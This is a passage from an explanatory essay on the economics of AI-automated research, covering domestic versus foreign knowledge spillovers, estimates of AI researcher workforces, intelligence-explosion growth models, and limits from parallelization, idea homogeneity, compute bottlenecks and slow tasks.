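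In *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects*, Ramondo, Rodriguez-Clare and Saborio-Rodriguez (2016) offer an additional explanation, which concerns large countries. The usual models treat a country as a single point, where every firm can reach every customer without cost. Ramondo and colleagues treat it as a collection of regions with costly trade between them, and argue that the single-point assumption is largely responsible for the wrong predictions.

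Suppose a large country has ten regions and a small one has a single region of the same size. If goods move freely among the ten, each producer in the large country has ten times as many nearby customers. The large country has no advantage if moving goods between two of its regions costs as much as sending them abroad. Real countries are somewhere in between. An AI leader could therefore gain scale without other countries by making it cheaper to move goods and knowledge within its own borders, but only up to the size of its whole domestic market.

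### A leader that runs ahead

A country that pulls far ahead may get less and less from other countries. Gross and Klein built a model in which some ideas, such as the computer, are useful everywhere, and others, such as the fix for a problem with a particular tunnel, are useful only where somebody found them. In the model, inventors draw on general ideas from the whole world and local ideas from their own area.

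In one model, the leading countries are like one of two skaters pulling a sled on elastic cords. If one skater speeds up, she moves ahead easily until her cord tightens and she has to pull more of the weight. Similarly, a country that suddenly gets better at inventing grows quickly until the rest of the world's ideas are too far behind to help much. Its researchers then become less productive. This could explain part of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, even if ideas in general have not become harder to find. The model is a simulation, though, and the result depends on how much inventors need general ideas from elsewhere. If a leader could produce enough of those ideas itself, the rest of the world would hold it back much less.

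When a large country starts contributing to world research, total discovery speeds up, but inventors in the older leading countries more often find that someone else has had an idea first. In the model, they then produce fewer and less valuable patents for the same effort.

Such crowding occurred in mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effect on American mathematicians in a 2012 paper, which Iaria and colleagues cite as evidence that outstanding newcomers can harm others in their field when the number of university posts and journal pages is fixed. Mathematics can still gain when individual careers suffer, because a theorem is just as useful whoever proves it. But the case shows that a field's output may rise by less than the newcomers produce, if the people they displace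 produce less.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these measurements come from economies where people did the research and output grew by a few percent a year. The foreign share of growth is the figure most likely to change. If the United States multiplied its research effort by ten while other countries' effort stayed the same, a 60:40 split between domestic and foreign research would become roughly 94:6, assuming that discovery rises in proportion to effort and that the other countries have no AI researchers of their own. If every country multiplied its effort by ten, the split would not change.

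Faster growth would also make old ideas less valuable. At 30 percent a year, technology would improve about eighteenfold in the 11 years that an invention used to take to reach another country, and most foreign inventions would be obsolete by the time they arrived. But AI systems would probably shorten the delay. Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty in reaching the frontier today is finding the important work among millions of papers, and AI systems can read far more of them than any scientist. They would have less of an advantage with tacit knowledge, which still has to come from the people who have it.

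Better researchers might gain more from foreign discoveries. When the war interrupted the exchange of knowledge, the output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the less productive half. Part of that gap exists because people who publish a lot have more output to lose. The rest suggests that able scientists make better use of frontier knowledge. Keller similarly reports that industries that spent more on their own research caught up faster with the leading country. If the same is true of AI researchers, a leader that runs millions of them would depend less on foreign discoveries for its growth but gain more from each one.

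The evidence on customers probably carries over better, because a company has to recover the cost of research whether people or AI systems do it. AI systems could lower that cost. If a new drug needed $250 million of additional revenue instead of $2.5 billion, a country could pay for it with a tenth of the sales and would depend less on foreign patients. But both laboratory work and clinical trials would have to become ten times cheaper, and trials still require real patients and years of waiting.

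## Adding AI researchers: how an economy could make its own scale

A country that loses contact with foreign laboratories can try to do their work itself. With human researchers this takes decades, but an AI leader could add AI researchers as fast as it could get chips to run them. On the most optimistic estimates, it could have a larger research workforce within its borders than the whole world has today.

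### Twenty million researchers at one company

Chan and colleagues get their figure of 20 million AI researchers by dividing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the number an AI system generates in a human researcher's eight-hour working day. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

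10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million human researchers across all fields, so one company could run more than twice as many AI researchers. A researcher-day might take ten times more or ten times fewer tokens than the benchmark suggests, so the number of AI researchers could range from 2 million to 200 million. Even 2 million would be at least a fifth of the number of human researchers.

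The calculation assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost no more to run than today's, but they may cost more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use AI, reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November. But even if an expert-level system needed 50 times as many tokens as the benchmark runs, OpenAI could still run 400,000 AI researchers, far more than the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ.

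The 20 million would also take up all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that serve its customers. If the company set aside a tenth of those chips for research, it would have 2 million researchers. But OpenAI is only one company, and a leading country would probably have several.

This workforce could grow much faster than a human one. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the number of AI researchers that the same chips could run grew at those rates, it would increase a hundredfold in somewhere between eight months and just over two years. Part of the fall in prices came from better chips, so growth on the same chips would take longer than that. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

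If American research effort grew a hundredfold while other countries' stayed the same, and discovery rose in proportion, the share of American growth that comes from foreign research would fall from about 40 percent to below 1 percent. But the AI researchers would have to work in every field, and the benchmark tested them only on AI research.

### How better software adds researchers

When AI systems do all the research on AI, better software expands the workforce that improves the software. In Kremer's loop, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas supported a larger population. Each round of that loop took a generation, but a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately.

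Let A be the quality of AI software. There are two ways in which a higher A can raise research effort, E. If the improvement lets a model run on less computing power, the same chips run more copies, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. If it makes training more efficient, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that such a model adds as much to effective effort as a proportional increase in numbers, though they call this assumption questionable. In both cases E = k · A, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. With this E, the idea production function gives

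growth rate of A = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if the exponent λ − β is positive, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

This loop doesn't require more chips, more buyers or more foreign discoveries. It is the strongest argument that an AI leader could create its own scale, because with r above 1 the leader's progress would accelerate even if its supply of chips had stopped growing.

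### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

With Chan and colleagues' averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times. They round this up to nine. At the current pace, software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so the nine doublings take

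4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doublings | Software quality (start = 1) | Months elapsed | Pace of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

At a constant pace, the same nine doublings would take more than three years. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress takes about five weeks.

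If the doublings continued past the ninth in the same pattern, there would be infinitely many before the end of the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 at some point, because software cannot improve beyond what the hardware and the laws of physics allow. Nobody knows how far off that point is.

The outcome depends heavily on λ and β. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, each doubling would take 23 percent longer than the last, and nine of them would take almost nine years. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump that would come from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats that jump separately and predicts that AI progress will be much faster soon after full automation, whether or not it then keeps accelerating. Limits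 on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and on how many experiments the chips can run, would reduce both the initial jump and any later acceleration.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r, can be estimated from history. When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, Jones's formula for long-run growth implies that r equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Equivalently, r is the time research effort takes to double divided by the time software quality takes to double.

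Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year, doubling every 9.7 months. On Tadepalli's main estimate, software efficiency doubled about every 9 months, which gives an r of 1.07. With the same growth in staff, Forethought's efficiency doubling time of about 6 months would give an r of 1.6, and the 4.5 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation would give 2.1.

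Other estimates vary just as much:

| What the estimate measures | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running costs of AI models, with other efficiency data | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. That field is also the most relevant, because the AI researchers would be language models or something close to them. But the range for the third area in Chan and colleagues' average, 0.38 to 2.71, is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

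The historical figures could mislead in either direction. They mostly measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently the models run. They leave out many improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Some count as researchers only the people who published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

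The most serious problem for an isolated leader is that computing power was growing rapidly in all these years. Some software improvements are very useful only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a great deal of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. If the leader's stock of chips stopped growing, it would make fewer discoveries of this kind, and r would be lower than the record suggests.

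### Better researchers as well as more of them

The idea production function treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection also applies to 20 million copies of a model that is less than expert.

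Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary to some extent. AI systems can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. Software progress can make AI systems more efficient at the tasks they already do, or able to do a larger share of the tasks.

Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

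When technology improves by 1 percent, each chip does η percent more work on automated tasks, and the share of work that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The last parameter, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, with 0 meaning that it can't at all.

With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, the AI systems finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for people to do the others. If only capability improves, the AI systems take over more tasks, but the same chips have to be shared among all of them, so each task gets less computing power.

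Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, which was developed by the AI evaluation organization METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's test tasks vary in length, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. If AI systems could do half of all research work, one more doubling would bring them to 80 percent and another to 92 percent. But Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software, and most of the rest came from more computing power.

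The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. The firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. Acceleration lasted in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

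In this model, efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, as population growth increases the number of human researchers. A leader that cannot get more chips can add AI researchers only through efficiency gains.

### Train once, run many copies

A leader whose stock of chips is still growing has another source of increasing returns. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organization Epoch AI pointed out that a developer can justify spending far more on training a model than anyone would spend on educating one person, because every copy of the model benefits from the training.

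The argument divides computing power into the amount used to train the model, T, and the amount used to run it, I. A developer with twice the running power can run twice as many copies, so output is proportional to I.

Developers can also trade one use for the other. They can train a small model for longer than usual, so that it performs like a larger one and costs less to run. Or they can train less and have the model attempt each problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose that dividing training by x leaves output unchanged if running power rises by a factor of x^c. Output must then be proportional to

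I · T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. At c = 1, doubling training doubles what each unit of running power produces. A developer with twice as many chips can double both I and T, which quadruples output. If c is 0.5, doubling the chips multiplies output by 2.8.

This works only within limits. A developer can usually trade training against running costs over a range of a few factors of ten. That is enough for increasing returns, because a developer who expands both together doesn't need to keep trading one for the other. But every task has a level beyond which more training makes no useful difference. For example, a model that already translates perfectly can't improve with more training. Above that level, doubling the chips only lets the developer run twice as many copies, so returns become constant.

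Erdil and Besiroglu also imagine an economy in which AI systems make only chips. It uses half its chips for training and half for running copies of the AI. With c = 1, the second and third doublings of the chip stock take 62 and 42 percent as long as the first, so growth is hyperbolic. If a second economy of this kind starts with half the chips and half the training, it triples its stock while the first grows sixteenfold. By then, the first economy has more than ten times as many chips as the second.

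That comparison is useful only as an extreme case, because in the model the chips never wear out and the AI systems need no factories, materials or machines from anyone else.

### The same formula favours pooling

If doubling a country's chips quadruples its output, halving them cuts its output to a quarter. Two countries that each have half the world's chips and train their own models would together produce only half of what they could produce if they shared one. The next table shows what a country would produce alone, as a percentage of what the whole world could produce together.

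| Share of the world's chips | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | More training no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 56% | 65% | 75% |
| Half | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| A quarter | 6% | 13% | 25% |

The increasing returns that would let a leader build its own scale would therefore also make the world's scale more valuable, though not equally valuable to everyone. If c = 1 and the United States has 74 percent of AI computing capacity, as the Council of Economic Advisers estimates, it could produce 55 percent of the pooled output alone, and all the other countries together could produce 7 percent. If they had been dividing the pooled output in proportion to their chips, the United States would lose about a quarter of its share in a split, and the others would lose about three quarters of theirs. The American lead would grow from less than three to one in chips to about eight to one in output.

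As with a divided research pool, a leader with less than half of the world's chips would fall behind if the other countries trained their models together. But if ten other countries each trained separately with 6 percent of the chips, a leader with 40 percent would produce more than four times as much as all ten combined.

Countries could get most of these gains without sending each other chips, by sharing the cost of training one model and running copies at home. A company that sells the use of its model abroad achieves something similar, because foreign customers help pay for the training. If a developer publishes a trained model, any country can run it without training its own. A smaller country's output is then proportional to its own I and to the developer's T.

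### How far the loop had got by late 2026

AI systems already do a large part of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Chan and colleagues recount that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

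The best outside measurement of the effect on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

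That estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

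Much of the evidence comes from models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A new method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI systems doing much of the research, so a faster pace does not prove that AI systems caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason step by step arrived. But METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of nearly all of that earlier acceleration. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.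 If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from its own models.

At OpenAI, AI agents worked fewer hours in total than the research staff until June 2026. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But an agent's workday is worth less than a person's. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and people still chose what to work on.

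In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish a task with no help at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Takes a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In Tadepalli's terms, capability is rising quickly but people still slow part of the work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in time horizons and project that AI systems would complete research projects of several months by mid-2028.

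None of these measurements shows whether r is above 1. Both companies' computing power was growing in this period, but a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Chan and colleagues think AI systems have not reached that point but are probably getting close. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

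Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other AI developers. Research is therefore already divided between companies within the leading country, as well as between countries. If four equal companies each train their own models, and c = 1, their combined output is a quarter of what it would be if they worked together. The leading country could quadruple its output without foreign chips or discoveries by merging the companies' research and training, but it would give up the competition between them.

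## Why more AI researchers may not bring proportionally more discovery

An AI leader can create its own scale with AI researchers only if adding more of them keeps speeding up discovery. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up discovery by the same proportion, whether a country starts with two thousand or twenty million. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no field can absorb unlimited numbers of researchers at once. Copies of one model may also produce the same ideas, run short of experiments, or be held up by work that AI systems cannot speed up. Other countries could help more with some of these problems than with others.

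### Work that has to happen in order

Two research teams that do the same work discover no more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into separate useful pieces.

Some research is hard to divide because each step depends on the result of the last. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

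Suppose a discovery takes ten experiments of a week each, and each experiment has ten possible results, which determine what to try next. A million researchers would need ten weeks, the same as one researcher, unless they ran every possible follow-up in advance. To finish in one week that way, they would have to run about 1.1 billion experiments instead of ten.

Trammell's paper on the subject, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, therefore adds a new term to the standard model. "Parallelization technology" covers the tools and methods that people or AI systems use to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. It puts a ceiling, P, on how much research effort a field can use at any moment:

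useful research effort = the smaller of E and P

An accurate simulator of the robot factory would raise P, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better software for coordinating teams of AI agents would also raise P.

The outcome depends on how quickly P, the ceiling, rises. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E doubles whenever software quality, A, does. Suppose each doubling multiplies P by 2^p. If p is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the researchers and the standard result holds. If p is lower, the ceiling eventually limits research, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(pλ−β). Progress then accelerates only if p is above β/λ. With Chan and colleagues' averages for AI software, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the threshold is 0.72, so each doubling of software quality must raise the ceiling by more than 65 percent. If p were 0.8 and the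 ceiling already limited research today, a tenfold speed-up would take about five years instead of 17 months.

Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. Easier coordination could raise P a great deal, but only once, and the number of AI researchers might then outgrow P again.

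Experiments with small teams of AI agents show that the benefit of dividing work depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams with single agents on the same computing budget. On planning tasks in which each step constrains the next, every type of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. On web navigation, where agents can search separately, decentralized teams did 9.2 percent better. The planning losses came from splitting up a chain of reasoning, so they do not show that having spare chips would make an AI leader worse off.

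Coordination also gets harder as teams grow. If every agent communicated with every other, 10,000 agents would form about 50 million pairs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found in experiments that unstructured communication became a burden as teams grew, and that a clearer structure reduced the burden. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a case in which two agents duplicated each other's work on two software features within 13 minutes. One of them had posted a note claiming the second feature, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right file.

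Better organization can recover some of these losses. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialized roles wrote chip programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those written by agents working independently. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six isolated agents improved the training of a small language model by about 28 percent less than a coordinated team did, though they also ran fewer experiments. The isolated agents' best versions were incompatible, so nobody could combine their improvements.

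In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent and a group of four the same total budget. The four agents, working separately, did better on three of four tasks. Their average score in a programming contest was 21 percent higher, but they gained nothing on training a small language model. Progress slowed in every arrangement as the records of past attempts grew, because the agents made smaller and more cautious changes. When the researchers erased those records and restarted a team from its best solution, the team improved by another 9.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent when it kept them. Some of the diminishing returns therefore come from how developers run the agents, which they can fix without help from abroad.

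Foreign researchers cannot shorten a chain of experiments either, but if they have already completed it and published the answer, everyone else can skip it. The limit on how many researchers can usefully work on one problem also makes a leader's extra researchers less useful on that problem. If the limit is a million, a leader with 20 million researchers and a rival with 2 million solve the problem equally fast. But the leader can work on 20 such problems at once, while the rival can work on only two.

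### Copies with the same ideas

Even a well-coordinated team may overlook the best idea if all its members think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the Einsteins would all have had the same biases.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how varied AI-generated research ideas are. They used five models, each in five set-ups, to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. For each idea, they gave the model five recent papers and asked for something new. They then used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers to calculate the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for AI-generated ideas, 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The AI-generated ideas were more alike than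 the human papers in every field except mathematics.

Using different models closed only about a third of the gap. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. About 90 percent of the AI systems' ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent posed a new research question.

Four of the five models were fairly small, so the results may be weak evidence about the best systems. But the strongest model, GPT-5.4, produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the others. It was also the only one whose ideas resembled papers that were cited about as often as later human work. Better models may therefore produce better ideas that are also more alike.

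Measures of similarity can exaggerate how much AI systems converge. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined an earlier study that had found language models converging on the same answers. They showed that answers to one question tend to look alike even when they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of such answers were similar enough to count as converging by the earlier study's threshold. Some excess similarity remained, and 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time that they collected from 15 models compared it to a river. But the earlier study had no human answers for comparison, and changing the instructions made the models' answers more varied. Tang and Yang compare AI systems with people, though part of the gap they found could arise because AI-generated proposals share a format that published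 papers do not.

More variety is useful only if the additional ideas are good. People may have a wider range of ideas because they have more bad ones. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) considers this possibility and, as its title indicates, rejects it. Tang and Yang found that AI-generated ideas resembled papers with 21 percent fewer citations than later human work. But only the human papers had already been selected for publication, and the citations of similar papers are a weak predictor of a given paper's own citations.

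A formula from statistics shows how much shared errors could matter. Suppose that N researchers each judge how promising a research direction is, and that the correlation between any two researchers' errors is ρ. Together they provide as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent researchers. With a correlation of only 0.01, 20 million copies are worth 100 independent researchers. A thousand foreigners whose errors are just as correlated with one another, but unrelated to those of the copies, would add the equivalent of another 91. The correlations are invented, and the formula applies only to judgments about the same question. But it shows how a small independent group could improve a leader's choice of research directions more than any number of additional copies. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), adding identical agents likewise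 produced more and more redundant answers, and mixed groups did better.

An outside view can also end a fruitless search. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on commercial systems. On one system, the agent made more than 150 rounds of changes without resolving a conflict between two goals. A person then solved the problem by adding a separate final processing step, which was outside the agent's search.

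Access to the rest of the world could therefore help most where AI copies lack variety, and a leader might get much of the benefit by reading foreign papers. But foreign researchers have to remain independent, because they may start to have the same ideas if they all use the leader's models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent. In a small trial in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), an AI system proposed overlapping projects to 4 of 24 researchers. AI does not always narrow research, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes how AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, drew more basic research towards proteins whose structure had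 been unknown.

A leader could try to create variety at home by training models in different ways and listening to its own human scientists. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because models are far easier to alter than brains. Several competing companies may also produce more varied models than one company would. A leader that merged its AI companies to save on training would lose some of that variety and might need foreign ideas more.

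### Whether ideas can replace experiments

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests in AI research take computing power. If better thinking can replace experiments, a leader can keep adding researchers without adding chips. If not, the extra researchers will have to wait for results.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments are equally important at the start, and the number of researchers then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. The next table shows how much research effort would grow, before any loss from duplicated work.

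| Elasticity σ | What it means | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Researchers easily replace experiments | about 330-fold |
| 1 | Intermediate case | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Researchers mostly need more experiments | 2-fold |
| 0 | Each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition, when λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as technology advances, which they consider implausible. If σ is exactly 1, the result depends on the weight of experiments in research. With Chan and colleagues' averages, a weight above about 28 percent would prevent acceleration.

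One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company responds by buying computing power rather than hiring people, the more easily this implies the two can replace each other. The resulting estimate was 2.58.

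But as models grow, a full-scale experiment needs more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments a company could run, rather than its total computing power, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

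The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, which makes the lower estimate particularly unreliable. But the higher estimate also changed more than it should have when they accounted for model size.

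How much additional AI researchers discover may depend on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for acceleration. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the shortage of experiments would become less serious. Small tests could still miss some discoveries, such as the transformer, which shows most of its advantage only at large scale.

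Outside computing, each experiment may need its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents tested ways of controlling robots, with one physical robot for each agent. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that worked. Adding agents without robots would have produced more ideas but no more tests.

The rest of the world could help here with both equipment and results. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so access to everyone else's chips would let an American leader run relatively few additional AI experiments. In biology, chemistry and physics, it would probably have a much smaller share of the laboratories, instruments and patients. Experimental results are also nonrival, so a foreign laboratory that publishes an expensive test, even a failed one, saves others from running it. Cunningham and colleagues add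 that high-quality data could also run short, and most traffic to ChatGPT, one possible source of data, comes from abroad.

### Tasks that stay slow

Research includes tasks other than thinking and experimenting, such as applying for permission and recruiting patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks that are all necessary. If some tasks become much faster and others do not, the slow ones increasingly determine the pace of research.

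Suppose a project consists of ten consecutive tasks of ten weeks each, and AI systems make nine of them instantaneous. The project then takes 10 weeks instead of 100. Even infinitely capable AI systems could not shorten it further without speeding up the tenth task. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

In Benjamin Jones's model, the same 90 percent automation can speed up progress by as much as 225 times. He assumes that people account for two thirds of research spending and equipment for the rest, and that the equipment also becomes infinitely productive. The tasks that still need people then account for 10 percent of two thirds, or a fifteenth, of both the original spending and the original delay. Removing the rest of the delay makes research 15 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, which pays for 15 times as much work on them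 and brings the total speedup to 15 × 15, or 225 times.

The second factor of 15 is available only if more staff can speed up the remaining tasks. More staff can speed up the inspection of a million samples, but not a five-year wait to see which patients survive.

| Share of human tasks automated | Staff cannot speed up the rest | Staff can speed up the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times as fast | 4 times |
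| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 225 times |
| 99% | 150 times | 22,500 times |

The figures in the last column come from the model's formula with its bottleneck parameter, θ, set to −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found a median θ of about −1. That study measured how the contributions of different team members combine, so its estimate may not hold when machines become millions of times better than people.

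Computers can do calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that much. In Benjamin Jones's model, making all the current non-human inputs to research infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI systems could replace only half of those inputs, because the rest were telescopes, buildings and materials, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Physical inputs like these limit drug development and particle physics much more than pure mathematics and software.

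Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy and call the slow tasks "weak links". They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since then, even if existing machines had kept improving. When they extend the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In their scenario where AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

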